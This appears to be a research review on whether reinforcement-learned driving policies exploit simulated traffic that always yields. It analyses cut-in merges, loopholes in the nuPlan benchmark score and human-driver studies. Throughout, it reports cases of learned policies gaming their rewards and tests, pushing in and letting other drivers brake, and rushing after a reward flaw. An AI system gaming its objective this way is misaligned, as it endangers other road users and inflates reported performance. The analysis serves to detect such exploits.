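Tang's headline improvement, from 63% to 98%, compares different drivers in different traffic. The 63% is for a rule-based car among other rule-based cars, while the 98% is for the final policy in the mix it trained in, where about 40% of the other cars were copies of itself. Among IDM cars alone, the final policy scored 93.2%, slightly below the first policy's 94.8%. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the extra training brought no measurable gain in the original traffic. All of these tests were in simulation.

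### Policies that force their way in

In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Saxena, Bae and colleagues put the ego vehicle in a lane that was about to end, beside slow traffic. The cars were 4 m long and the gaps between them only 0.5 to 3 m, so the ego vehicle could merge only if another driver made room. The policy learned to edge into the next lane repeatedly until it could move in. In traffic without random stops and starts, it succeeded in 90% of episodes among cooperative drivers and 87% among aggressive ones. Two conventional planners that did not account for other drivers' reactions succeeded in 18% to 36%.

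This persistence worked in the simulator because each driver decided at random, five times a second, whether to slow for a car edging in from the side. A driver with a 10% chance of slowing at each step would slow at least once in two seconds about 65% of the time. A real driver who has decided not to let someone in does not reconsider that often. Once the ego vehicle was directly in front, every simulated driver yielded, including the aggressive ones, which may explain why aggressive traffic reduced the success rate so little.

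This policy is not clearly an exploit. Saxena and colleagues note that people also rely on other drivers to open gaps in dense traffic, so some of the behaviour could be legitimate. In successful episodes, the policy's closest distance to another car averaged 0.30 to 0.38 m, but the conventional planners came about as close, so the crowded road explains much of that closeness. The reward had no term for other drivers' braking, and the study does not report that braking.

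Lubars and colleagues also built a merge in which the highway cars had to slow down to let the ego vehicle in. They compared a learned policy with a conventional planner that predicted other cars' paths without considering how those cars would react to its plan. The learned policy sometimes crashed, but it merged faster and more smoothly than the planner did with any of the hundreds of settings they tried. Learning how other cars would react therefore gave the policy an advantage. Because every merge required highway cars to slow down, the experiment cannot show whether the policy would have chosen a considerate merge if one had been available.

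An obvious response is to penalize the policy when the follower brakes, as Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019) did in *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Every tenth of a second, their reward subtracts 0.015 times the follower's deceleration divided by 4.5 m/s². The policy gains 1 point for completing a merge and loses 1 for a collision. Because gentle braking takes longer, the total penalty depends almost entirely on how much speed the follower loses. If the follower slows by 5 m/s, the policy loses about 0.17 points, whether the braking is gentle or at the simulated emergency limit of 9 m/s². The penalty therefore does little to discourage harsh braking more than gentle braking.

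With little or no penalty for jerk, Lin and colleagues' policies had no collisions in about 19,000 test merges for each setting. However, they counted a merge as successful if the car completed it without a stop or collision, "regardless of braking by the main-road vehicles". The policies merged ahead of the nearest follower more than 80% of the time, but this often preserved the order in which the cars arrived, so it does not prove that they cut in. Lin and colleagues do not report how hard the followers braked, so it is unclear whether the penalty for making them brake made any difference.

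The clearest measurements come from Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, who trained merging policies in the same simulated traffic with different rewards. Cars on the highway followed IDM at about 26 m/s. In training, half of those in the lane next to the slip road were uncooperative. The reward combined two scores:

reward = (own score) × cos φ + (others' score) × sin φ

The ego vehicle's score rewards speed but deducts points for going faster than the car ahead. The others' score rewards the ego vehicle for entering a large gap near its centre, no slower than the car behind. At φ = 0° only the ego vehicle's score counts, at 45° both scores count equally, and at 90° only the others' score counts. A crash deducts 20 points in every case. Poots tested each policy in 100 merges.

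| Result | Own score only (0°) | Equal weight (45°) | Others' score only (90°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard braking by at least one car | 9% | 2% | 7% |
| Follower less than 10 s from a collision at current speeds | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Merges far from the centre of the gap | 19% | 6% | 36% |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The self-interested policy caused more than four times as many hard-braking incidents as the policy with equal weights, and it merged about 4.6 m/s slower than the surrounding traffic. According to Poots, its near misses came mainly from badly placed merges in front of faster cars. It crashed only once, so its collision rate alone would make it look nearly as safe as the others.

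With 100 merges per policy, the difference between 9 and 2 hard-braking incidents could be partly luck. The count also includes braking by the ego vehicle. This matters most for the policy that considered only the others, where the ego vehicle braked hard in four of the seven incidents because it often merged badly behind the car ahead.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) shows in simulation that the objective has the same effect on a planner that does not use reinforcement learning. A selfish car merged into a small gap and made the human driver behind it brake. When the researchers added a penalty for inconveniencing that driver, the car left a larger gap, and when the penalty was weighted heavily enough, the driver could keep a steady speed.

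## How much do test scores depend on the simulated traffic?

Replacing the simulated drivers around a planner usually changes its score on the nuPlan benchmark by less than ten points out of 100, but in dense traffic the change can be more than half the score. A planner is any program that chooses the ego vehicle's path, whether engineers wrote its rules or it learned them. Two studies tested existing planners among IDM cars and then among learned traffic agents, but their results differ on which planners score better in each kind of traffic.

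### How nuPlan scores a drive

Karnchanachari and colleagues built nuPlan from 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Each test starts from a moment in a recording, with every road user in its recorded position. The planner then controls the ego vehicle for 15 seconds, while the simulator moves the other cars by log replay or IDM. The score for the scene is

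(collisions × road area × direction × minimum progress) × (5T + 5P + 4S + 2C)/16

The benchmark averages this score over all scenes, and researchers usually multiply the average by 100. *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) describes how each part works.

| Part | Full marks | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
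| Collisions | No collision that is the ego vehicle's fault | 0 for hitting a road user, ½ for an object such as a traffic cone |
| Road area | Stays on lanes, junctions and parking areas | 0 |
| Direction | At most 2 m of driving against oncoming traffic | ½, or 0 after 6 m |
| Minimum progress | At least 20% of the human driver's progress | 0 |
| T, time to collision | Always more than 0.95 s from a collision at current speeds | 0 |
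| P, progress | As far along the route as the human driver | In proportion |
| S, speed limit | Never exceeds it | Less for longer and larger excesses |
| C, comfort | Acceleration and jerk stay within set limits | 0 |

A planner that makes 80% of the human driver's progress and does everything else perfectly scores 94. One that makes full progress but gets too close to the car ahead once scores 69, and one that drives into another car scores 0.

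The score barely reflects what a cut-in does to the driver behind. T ignores cars behind the ego vehicle, and C covers only the ego vehicle's own movements. Dauner and colleagues list three kinds of at-fault collision: hitting something stationary, hitting a moving road user with the front of the ego vehicle, and a side collision while the ego vehicle is in a junction or across several lanes. The list does not include being hit from behind. A planner can therefore enter a 10 m gap, make the follower brake as hard as the simulator allows and still score 100. Even if the follower hits the ego vehicle from behind, the planner may lose no points.

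Researchers mostly report results on two sets of scenes, Val14 and Test14-hard. Val14 has up to 100 scenes of each of 14 types, such as lane changes and turns. For each type, Test14-hard has the 20 scenes out of 100 candidates on which PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, scored lowest.

Karnchanachari and colleagues warned that a planner that drives the ego vehicle by IDM might have an unfair advantage because it shares its assumptions with the surrounding cars. In reactive traffic, their IDM planner scored 0.76 out of 1, the best of their first four planners. UrbanDriver, which imitates human driving, scored 0.67.

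### SMART in place of IDM

Hagedorn and colleagues tested for such effects by replacing the IDM cars with SMART agents, which they trained on 150,000 nuPlan scenes. The model predicts each half-second of movement from the previous second. Over eight seconds, its cars ended up on average 0.75 m from where the real ones had been, compared with 9.6 m for IDM cars. The SMART cars also changed lanes, made U-turns and stopped at the roadside, none of which IDM cars do.

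SMART gives each possible movement a probability, and Hagedorn and colleagues always chose the most likely one so that a repeated test would give the same result. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in, and the model gives another driver a 70% chance of slowing and a 30% chance of carrying on. The simulated driver then slows every time, so a planner that relies on this is never tested against a driver who carries on. SMART traffic can therefore hide an exploit, just as IDM traffic does.

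The study's 14 drivers are 13 planners and a replay of the human driver's recorded path. Six of the planners learned by imitating recorded driving. Four are hybrids, which combine a learned model with hand-written rules, and two use only rules. The last, CaRL, learned through reinforcement learning. The table shows the average change in score when SMART cars replaced IDM cars.

| Type of planner | Number | Val14 | Test14-hard |
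|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation-learned | 6 | −5.17 | −2.83 |
| Hybrid | 4 | −3.25 | −4.75 |
| Rule-based | 2 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement-learned (CaRL) | 1 | −3 | −3 |

Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that scores fall most in simple scenes for imitation-learned planners and in hard scenes for rule-based ones. But the averages behind this conclusion come from very few planners and have no margins of error. The rule-based average on Val14 combines PDM-Closed, whose score fell four points, with the IDM planner, whose score did not change.

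The drop among imitation-learned planners is more relevant to exploits, because these planners learned from recordings of people and couldn't have discovered in training which maneuvers IDM cars would accommodate. They still lost more points on Val14 than CaRL, which had trained partly among IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues suggest that IDM traffic inflates planners' scores in general, because its cars leave large gaps and yield early. The imitation-learned planners' designers may also have used scores in IDM traffic to choose which version to publish, which would fit a planner to that traffic without any reinforcement learning.

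Forced merges do not seem to explain the losses, because the losses would then be largest in lane-change scenes, where ten of the 13 planners scored higher among SMART cars than among IDM cars. CaRL gained half a point in these scenes, but lost 10.9 points in scenes behind a long vehicle and 9.9 in scenes that began with the car stationary in traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues attribute the better lane changes to SMART cars responding to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, which IDM cars ignore. The problem is particularly bad when two IDM drivers are in adjacent lanes, because neither responds to the other until one suddenly appears ahead.

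### CaRL and dense traffic

CaRL is the only one of these planners that learned by trial and error in nuPlan's simulator, so it is the most likely to have learned an exploit there. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaRL* that each training scene had an equal chance of containing IDM or replayed cars, although Hagedorn and colleagues describe the planner as trained with IDM agents. Replayed cars never yield, so a habit of pushing in would often have caused crashes in the scenes that contained them, unless the policy learned to tell the two kinds of traffic apart.

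The reward gave CaRL little reason to avoid making the driver behind brake. At each step, the policy earned reward for the share of the route it had just covered. Speeding, straying from the middle of the lane, discomfort and an imminent collision reduced this amount, and a collision while the car was moving ended the episode. The reward had no term for braking by other cars. Its collision forecast included cars behind, but covered only the next second. The follower in the earlier cut-in example, 10 m back and closing at 5 m/s, is two seconds from contact, so it would not trigger the penalty.

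Jaeger and colleagues also saw aggressive driving caused by the reward itself. A car that finished its route before the 15 seconds were up could earn no more reward, so it gained nothing by avoiding a crash after that point. Policies trained this way rushed to make progress and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers corrected this by adding a constant bonus for every step the car kept going without a serious failure.

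CaRL has two versions for nuPlan. The main one scored 91.3 among replayed cars and 90.6 among IDM cars on Val14. The other trained for twice as long, on a reward with the same weights as nuPlan's score, and reached 93.9 and 93.1. Hagedorn and colleagues report scores of 94 and 93, which match the second version. CaRL's high rank may therefore be partly due to a reward designed for the test. PDM-Closed has a similar advantage, since it simulates 15 candidate plans and picks one using a close copy of nuPlan's score.

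Among SMART cars, CaRL's score on Val14 fell from 93 to 90, but it still came first, one point ahead of PDM-Closed. On Test14-hard, its score fell from 85 to 82, and it led by eight points. These results do not suggest that CaRL depended heavily on IDM cars.

The results were different on a harder test. Hagedorn and colleagues used lane-change scenes from interPlan, a benchmark that adds cars to recorded scenes, with ten scenes at each of three traffic densities. The table lists the score among IDM cars first and the score among SMART cars second. GC-PGP, PlanCNN, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner are all trained by imitation.

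| Planner | Low density | Middle density | High density |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| GC-PGP | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

CaRL lost 37 points at high density, and Hagedorn and colleagues take this as a sign that it is sensitive to the traffic it trained in. But with only ten scenes, one scene that goes from a near-perfect score to a crash lowers the average by almost ten points, so CaRL's drop could come from about four scenes. Among IDM cars, CaRL scored far higher at high density than at middle density, which also shows how uneven these small samples are.

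At high density, the six imitation-learned planners lost 28 points on average, even though one of them scored zero in both kinds of traffic and so could not drop further. CaRL lost nine points more than that average, a difference of about one scene. This is too small to attribute to its training among IDM cars, particularly as Hagedorn and colleagues say that lane changes at this density are often infeasible.

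One illustrated run does resemble an exploit. CaRL has to cross several lanes of dense traffic to stay on its route, and it suddenly changes lane inside a junction. The move surprises another driver and the cars collide. Researchers would need to replay the same move with an IDM car in the other driver's place to find out whether CaRL had learned to rely on other cars braking.

### A second study points the other way

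*nuPlan-R* repeats the experiment with traffic generated by a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until each car has a plausible path. Like SMART, the model draws on recorded driving, and its cars match the variety of real paths more closely than IDM cars do. Yet the two studies' results differ on Test14-hard, the set of difficult scenes.

| Driver of the ego vehicle | IDM → SMART (Hagedorn and colleagues) | IDM → diffusion agents (*nuPlan-R*) |
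|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | 68 → 63 | 68.83 → 75.70 |
| PlanTF | 59 → 58 | 60.34 → 73.41 |
| GC-PGP | 43 → 41 | 42.80 → 46.13 |
| PDM-Closed | 76 → 74 | 75.19 → 67.33 |
| IDM planner | 62 → 55 | 62.26 → 57.49 |
| Replayed human driving | 69 → 64 | 68.80 → 85.85 |

The rule-based planners lose points in both studies. The imitation-learned planners lose points among SMART cars but gain among the diffusion agents, where Diffusion Planner overtakes PDM-Closed. The results differ most for replayed human driving, whose score falls by 5 points in one study and rises by 17 in the other. *nuPlan-R* did not test CaRL, the only reinforcement-learned planner, so CaRL's result comes from a single study.

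For the drivers in this table, the two studies' scores among IDM cars agree to within about 1.5 points. The scores disagree only when the new traffic agents replace the IDM cars, so differences in the scenes, the planners or the basic set-up are unlikely to be the cause.

A likely cause is that most cars in *nuPlan-R* may still be replays. The simulator ranks the surrounding cars by how much they interact with the ego vehicle. To save computing time and keep the traffic realistic, the diffusion model controls only a fixed number of the top-ranked cars, and the rest follow their recorded paths. By contrast, in the study by Hagedorn and colleagues, SMART replaces IDM for all the simulated vehicles.

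The replayed human driver can be used to check this explanation, because it follows the recorded path whatever happens and so does well only if the other cars stay close to the recording too. On Val14, it scored 94 when the other cars were replays, 80 when they were IDM cars and 76 when they were SMART cars. Jaeger and colleagues' detailed results show that only two parts of its score change among IDM cars. Its collision score falls from 98.8 to 85.6 and its time-to-collision score from 94.3 to 79.8. On a random selection of scenes, the replayed driver scored 94.25 in *nuPlan-R*'s traffic, up from 75.86 among IDM cars. The *nuPlan-R* traffic seems to leave room for the recorded path almost as reliably as full log replay does.

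This would also help imitation-learned planners, which tend to stay near the human path. On Val14, Diffusion Planner scored 90 among replayed cars and 83 among IDM cars, and PlanTF scored 85 and 77. Their gains in *nuPlan-R* go in the same direction.

This explanation is incomplete. PDM-Closed scored 93 on Val14 among both replayed and IDM cars, so a return towards replay should not have cost it eight points on Test14-hard. *nuPlan-R* suggests that rule-based planners benefit from the simple behaviour of IDM cars. It also reports that PDM-Closed and PlanTF both avoided a score of zero in about 80% of the hard scenes, but PDM-Closed reached at least half marks on every core measure in only 47% of scenes, compared with 67% for PlanTF. Varying the number of cars that the diffusion model controls would show how much of each change comes from the remaining replays.

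The way *nuPlan-R* selects reactive cars also affects cut-ins. A car ranks higher if it is close to the ego vehicle, moving at a different speed, or travelling at an angle to it. A follower in the same lane gains nothing from its angle, and little from its speed if both cars are moving at similar speeds, so crossing cars could outrank it in a busy junction. It would then follow its recording and not brake, which makes *nuPlan-R* poorly suited to judging cut-ins unless researchers check which cars were reactive.

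### Could the scoring explain the changes?

Both studies use the same closed-loop score, so its formula alone cannot make them disagree. But good driving can lose points under that formula when the traffic differs. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, argue that this partly explains the changes in both studies. Some of the score's measures compare the ego vehicle with the recorded human driver. More reactive traffic departs further from the recording, which makes the human's path harder to follow. A planner that sensibly drives differently loses points on those measures.

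Hajieghrary and colleagues tested this idea with their own planner in 150 Waymax scenes, all with IDM traffic. They scored it on 25 driving rules and compared it with a replay of the recorded human path. The planner scored 10.1 percentage points lower on the two rules that measured distance from that path. On 16 safety and traffic rules that did not refer to the recording, the average difference was 0.04 points, although the planner did worse on a few, including the speed limit. Removing the comparison with the recording from the scoring changed the planner's overall result from 44 losses and 32 wins to 30 losses and 34 wins. The other scenes were ties.

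The experiment shows that such measures can mislead, but it did not vary the traffic or use nuPlan's score. That score does not consider distance from the human driver's path. It uses the human driver as a reference only in the progress measure and the minimum-progress check.

Those two parts can still matter a great deal. In Jaeger and colleagues' results, PlanTF's score fell from 84.6 among replayed cars to 76.1 among IDM cars. Its average progress fell from 91% to 77% of the human driver's, and it passed the minimum-progress check in 90% of scenes, down from 99%. Every other part of its score improved slightly, including collisions. Jaeger and colleagues note that IDM cars regularly block the road, so a planner that waits behind one may lose points for failing to keep up with a human who never faced the obstruction. Hajieghrary and colleagues describe the same effect.

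The difference in scoring cannot explain why the results for replayed human driving conflict. A replay makes the same progress as the human driver, apart from small errors in following the path, so its progress scores hardly change with the traffic. Its fall of 5 points and its rise of 17 must come from collisions and near-collisions, which depend on what the other cars do. For the other planners, the traffic and the scoring may both contribute. Separating their effects would require published values for each part of the score, from both studies and for the same scenes.

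### What a change in score can show

Cross-testing can show that a planner depends on the traffic around it, but a drop in its score is weak evidence of an exploit when the scores of planners that never trained among IDM cars drop just as much. The same caution applies to the drop in Tang's merging test when copies of the policy replaced half of the IDM cars.

A score that stays steady when the simulated traffic changes does not rule out an exploit either. Most nuPlan scenes do not require the ego vehicle to force its way into a gap, so an exploit in the few that do can have little effect on the average score. SMART drivers may also yield to the same cut-in, and the score does not measure how hard they brake. A policy could force its way in front of other drivers in every dense merge and lose few points in either kind of traffic.

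In a fairer comparison, researchers train two copies of the same network, one among IDM cars and one among SMART cars, with the same reward and amount of practice, then test both copies in both kinds of traffic. If SMART traffic is harder, both copies should do worse in it. If the IDM-trained copy has adapted to IDM cars, its score should drop more in SMART traffic than the other copy's. Fu and colleagues made a similar comparison with IDM and replayed cars, and Hagedorn and colleagues propose training CaRL among SMART agents as a next step.

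Even this would show only overfitting in general. Isolating an exploit requires the test described earlier, which changes only how the other drivers respond. Researchers could freeze a trained policy and collect scenes in which it merges ahead of a follower. They would then rerun each scene several times from the same starting positions. The follower would keep its IDM speed and spacing but start braking immediately, after one second, after two seconds or not at all.

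IDM cars ignore the ego vehicle until it enters their lane, so if the simulation has no randomness, all versions of a scene are identical up to that moment. Any difference afterwards comes from the follower's response. In the earlier cut-in example, the follower would avoid a collision with a one-second delay, but with a two-second delay it would hit the ego vehicle unless the ego vehicle sped up or moved away.

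The measurements matter as much as the traffic. For every cut-in, the researchers should record the gap, the speed difference, the follower's hardest braking and how much speed the follower loses. They should also count every collision, including those from behind. Neither Hagedorn and colleagues nor *nuPlan-R* reports how hard the followers braked, although a simulator already calculates every car's movement and could easily save it.

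Training a second policy with the same network and reward, but among followers who sometimes react late or not at all, would help to identify the cause. If it waits at gaps that the first policy enters, the first policy learned to push in from its training traffic. If both enter, the reward may make the manoeuvre worthwhile even among unreliable drivers, or the second policy may not have encountered enough of them in training. Further runs could test whether the policy recognises a visible refusal by having unwilling followers close the gap early.

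The experiment would need far more than ten scenes. Measuring a failure rate near the 3.7% threshold from the earlier merging calculation to within one percentage point takes about 1,400 independent cut-ins, which simulators can easily produce. The result would be a curve of the policy's failure rate against drivers' willingness to yield. The cut-in is an exploit if, at real drivers' level of willingness, it fails too often to be worth attempting.

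## Do real drivers respond as the simulated ones do?

Real drivers tend to brake when a car cuts in dangerously close, as simulated drivers do, but their timing is different. A person may need more than a second to react to a surprise, but often starts braking before the other car has left its lane. People can also speed up to keep a car out, or change their response after a few encounters, which cars simulated with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) never do.

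### How people respond to a cut-in

Recordings of ordinary driving show that how drivers respond to a cut-in depends on the situation. *Naturalistic Driving Behavior Analysis under Typical Normal Cut-In Scenarios* reports that drivers tend to brake hard in critical cut-ins as the other car crosses the line. In less critical ones, some drivers brake and others do nothing. Zhang, Ma and Zhu (2019), in *Analysis of the Driver’s Breaking Response in the Safety Cut-in Scenario*, modelled the probability that a driver brakes and found that it varied with the traffic flow, the type of vehicle cutting in, and the distance and relative speed between the two vehicles.

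IDM accounts for distance and relative speed but not for the type of vehicle or the indicator. In *Analysis of driver response based on natural sensors and driving dataset*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the indicator was among the factors that influenced when people braked. How hard they braked depended on the speed difference and on how light it was.

The earlier merging calculation needs the share of drivers who fail to brake when a car enters a gap so small that they have to. A count of how often drivers brake would not show whether pushing in works, because someone who does nothing when a car enters 60 m ahead has not refused to yield. Near-crashes are the most useful evidence for estimating this share.

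*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) reconstructed 38 cut-ins from a study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving on American roads. In each one, a slower car in the next lane moved over abruptly and the driver behind had to brake. In 63% of cases, that driver began braking while the other car was still entirely in its own lane. A simulated car using the standard Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would not have begun braking until the other car entered its lane.

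The researchers then simulated each event again without the driver's reaction, so the car behind kept its speed. It hit the other car in 24 of the 38 events. In the remaining 14, the cars would have missed each other anyway.

These figures do not measure how often people yield. The original study found its near-crashes mainly by looking for sudden movements such as hard braking, so a driver who ignored a cut-in and came to no harm would rarely appear in the data. Olleja and colleagues also left out drivers who steered away instead of braking, and events involving distraction.

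The main aim was to check two simulated drivers that a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping uses to represent a "competent and careful" human. One, the threshold model, starts to react when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It takes a fixed 1.15 seconds to respond, and brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from a collision. The other, the predictive model, projects both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the risk.

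| Result | Human drivers | Threshold model | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events in which the driver braked | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Began braking while the other car was in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median start of braking compared with the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The threshold model crashed in three events in which the other car moved sideways quickly, while the real drivers avoided crashing in all three. These crashes show a weakness in trying to make IDM more human by adding a fixed reaction time, because people respond faster when the danger is more urgent. *A farewell to brake reaction times* (2016) describes the same dependence on urgency in rear-end conflicts. It explains braking as a fairly quick response to looming, the growth of the car ahead in the driver's view, rather than a slow reaction to a single moment of danger.

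Drivers still take time to react when surprised. In the *Simulator Study on the Response Time and Defensive Behavior of Drivers* (2022), 105 volunteers drove along a simulated city road until a car parked on the shoulder pulled out in front of them. On average, they took 1.05 seconds to perceive the danger and another 0.59 seconds to brake, about 1.64 seconds in total. In the worked cut-in example, a follower who could brake at 6 m/s² had to start braking within about 1.6 seconds. If the delay began when the ego vehicle crossed the line, roughly half of such drivers would brake too late, far more than the one in 27 at which cutting in stopped being worthwhile.

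In a real merge, the delay probably begins earlier, because the driver behind can see the other car drifting across. If the drift begins one second before the car crosses the line, only 0.64 seconds of the delay remain after the crossing, and braking at 1.8 m/s² would be enough to avoid contact. The merging car can therefore partly control how much warning the driver behind gets. Training among IDM cars does not teach a policy to do this.

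### People in driving simulators

In a driving simulator, researchers can control the car that pushes in and measure how people respond. The best-known planner of this kind comes from Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. It does not learn by trial and error. Instead, it contains a model of the human driver and chooses the actions that give the car the most reward once the person has responded:

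u_R* = arg max R_R(u_R, u_H*(u_R))

Here u_R is the car's planned sequence of actions, R_R is its reward, and u_H*(u_R) is the person's predicted response. The model assumes the person can foresee the car's next few moves and choose the best reply. The researchers inferred what the person values from examples of human driving. A policy trained among IDM cars solves a similar problem, except that IDM determines the response and the policy learns it through experience.

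Ten people drove alongside the planner in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. When the researchers rewarded the planner for slowing the person down, it merged in front, and the participants drove significantly slower than without that reward. The planner also blocked two lanes to make people move to a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to make them go first. These results show that a manoeuvre planned against a model of a driver can still work on people, although the participants did not behave exactly as the model predicted.

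In a related experiment, the same group asked eight people to drive either attentively or while playing a game on a phone. The planner edged towards the person's lane to test whether the driver was paying attention, and moved back if the driver seemed distracted.

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, tested a replica of this type of human model on drone recordings from German motorways. They tried to infer a driver's preferences from each of 5,581 lane changes and succeeded with 3,279. They then placed a simulated driver with those preferences in the same scene and gave it the exact future paths of the surrounding cars. It changed lane, as the human had, in only 40% of cases. It collided in 27%, stayed in its lane in 18% and left the road in 15%.

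Siebinga and colleagues tested how the model changes lanes but not how it responds to being cut off, and each simulated driver planned only a fifth of a second ahead. Even so, the two studies together suggest that a planner can influence people using a rather poor model of them. The planner can slow someone down if its model predicts only that the person will brake, but to choose a safe gap it also needs to predict when and how hard they will brake.

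Siebinga and colleagues add that a top-down simulator is much like a video game. It lacks the motion, looming and sense of risk of driving on a real road.

A later experiment tested a version of the same planner in a more realistic setting. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025) recruited 20 people for *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, and had them drive in pairs through a motorway merge wearing virtual-reality headsets. Each person completed 40 trials. The planner controlled the other car in half of them, but the participants believed they were always driving with each other.

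When two human drivers met, the one on the main road usually stayed in front and the other merged behind, but an IDM driver yields to any car that crosses the line first. When the planner controlled the merging car, it got in front about as often as a human driver did.

The trials with the planner had 11 collisions (about 3%), and the trials between people had three (about 1%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few collisions the experiment could have missed a real difference.

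Other measurements showed a clearer difference. Participants spent significantly longer watching the automated car, and after merging with it they reported feeling safe less often. Thirteen of the 20 noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently, although nobody had told them that two of the colours marked automated cars. One participant called those cars "aggressive, reckless". Of these 13, seven became more cautious in response, while five took the initiative, for example by speeding up to get ahead.

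The participants' discomfort may have had as much to do with jerky driving as with pushing in, since several complained of abrupt or uneven speed changes. The headsets also showed no rear-view mirrors, and most of the participants were students or researchers at one Dutch university. But the experiment shows that a count of collisions and completed merges, like the nuPlan score, can miss how a manoeuvre affects the other driver.

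A planner can be more considerate without being slower. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) asked 21 people to swap lanes with an automated car set to six levels of selfishness. Both cars merged faster when the planner balanced its own reward with the other driver's. Poots's results with simulated drivers are consistent with this.

### When people learn what to expect

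Most of these experiments measure how people respond on average, but the response can change with experience. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) had 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator encounter an automated car 36 times each, with the encounters split evenly among a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car used the same kind of planning as Sadigh and colleagues' and was rewarded for slowing the person down without a collision. Participants earned points for making progress and avoiding collisions.

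The online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or pass. They chose to pass significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first. The people in the simulator, who drove with a wheel and pedals, also got significantly further along the road by the end. They had practised without automated cars until they reached expert scores, so better control of the simulated car is unlikely to explain all of the change.

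The roundabout was an exception for the online group. People rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, and the change over time was not significant.

Participants in both groups risked only points, which may have made them bolder than they would be on a road, so the size of the change may not carry over to real traffic. But the pattern has appeared again. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports further studies, online and in person, which found that existing methods influence people correctly for a handful of interactions and then fail as people adapt.

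A fixed simulated driver cannot become more or less willing to yield as it encounters the policy repeatedly. IDM has no memory, so the same cut-in produces the same braking every time. Learned traffic agents have the same limitation if, like SMART, they use only a short history. To reproduce the effect, a simulator would need drivers that remember how the policy behaved in earlier episodes and adjust their willingness to yield.

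Adaptation could be a bigger problem for a fleet of automated cars than for one pushy human, because robotaxis from one company look alike and probably drive alike. An encounter with one can teach a driver what to expect from the rest, whereas a driver who is cut off by a stranger learns little about the next stranger.

A little adaptation by drivers would change which manoeuvre is better. Suppose that 1% of followers fail to brake at first, rising to 5% as people get used to the cars. With the rewards from the earlier merging calculation, the value of pushing in falls from 94 points to 70, while waiting is still worth 78. A policy that stopped learning before deployment would keep pushing in. The calculation is too pessimistic in counting every failure to brake as a crash, because a driver who deliberately doesn't brake is watching the other car and can still stop.

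Sagheb and colleagues propose making the automated car harder to predict. One version of their method rewards the car for leaving people unsure whether it is trying to avoid a collision. They tested this with delivery drones that crossed people's paths 25 times, and the results suggest that unpredictable drones kept people yielding for longer. On a road, unpredictability could do harm, because a following driver who cannot predict a merge has less time to prepare for it. It was also one of the main complaints about the automated cars in Scarì and colleagues' experiment.

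### People behind automated cars on real roads

Most of the road data on how people respond to automated cars concern a milder interaction, in which a person follows an automated car. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He used recordings from Waymo's cars to compare 264 cases of a person following an automated car with 1,376 cases of a person following another human. Each case lasted at least 15 seconds on a straight road, with neither car changing lanes.

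The researchers sorted most of the drivers into an aggressive and a non-aggressive group. The table gives the average time gap to the car ahead, with the number of drivers in brackets. The last row is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

| Group | Behind an automated car | Behind a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggressive | 2.75 s (89) | 2.69 s (892) |
| Aggressive | 2.24 s (112) | 1.98 s (358) |
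| Both groups | 2.46 s (201) | 2.48 s (1,250) |

Within each group, people left a longer gap behind automated cars, but the overall gaps were almost the same because a much larger share of the drivers behind automated cars fell into the aggressive group. Wen and colleagues also sorted the two sets of drivers separately, so "aggressive" may not mean quite the same in both. The data therefore do not clearly show that people keep further back from automated cars. Scarì and colleagues cite several road and simulator experiments in which people followed automated cars more closely or accepted shorter gaps around them, often because they trusted the cars or expected them to be predictable.

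Wen and colleagues also tested how well IDM describes people following automated cars. Even after they fitted its settings to these drivers, its typical error was 26–27% of the gap, compared with 20–21% for a model trained to imitate them. IDM was designed for following another car in a steady lane, so its error may be larger after a sudden cut-in. These recordings cannot show how large that error is, because they contain no cut-ins and the drivers' average braking was below 0.6 m/s².

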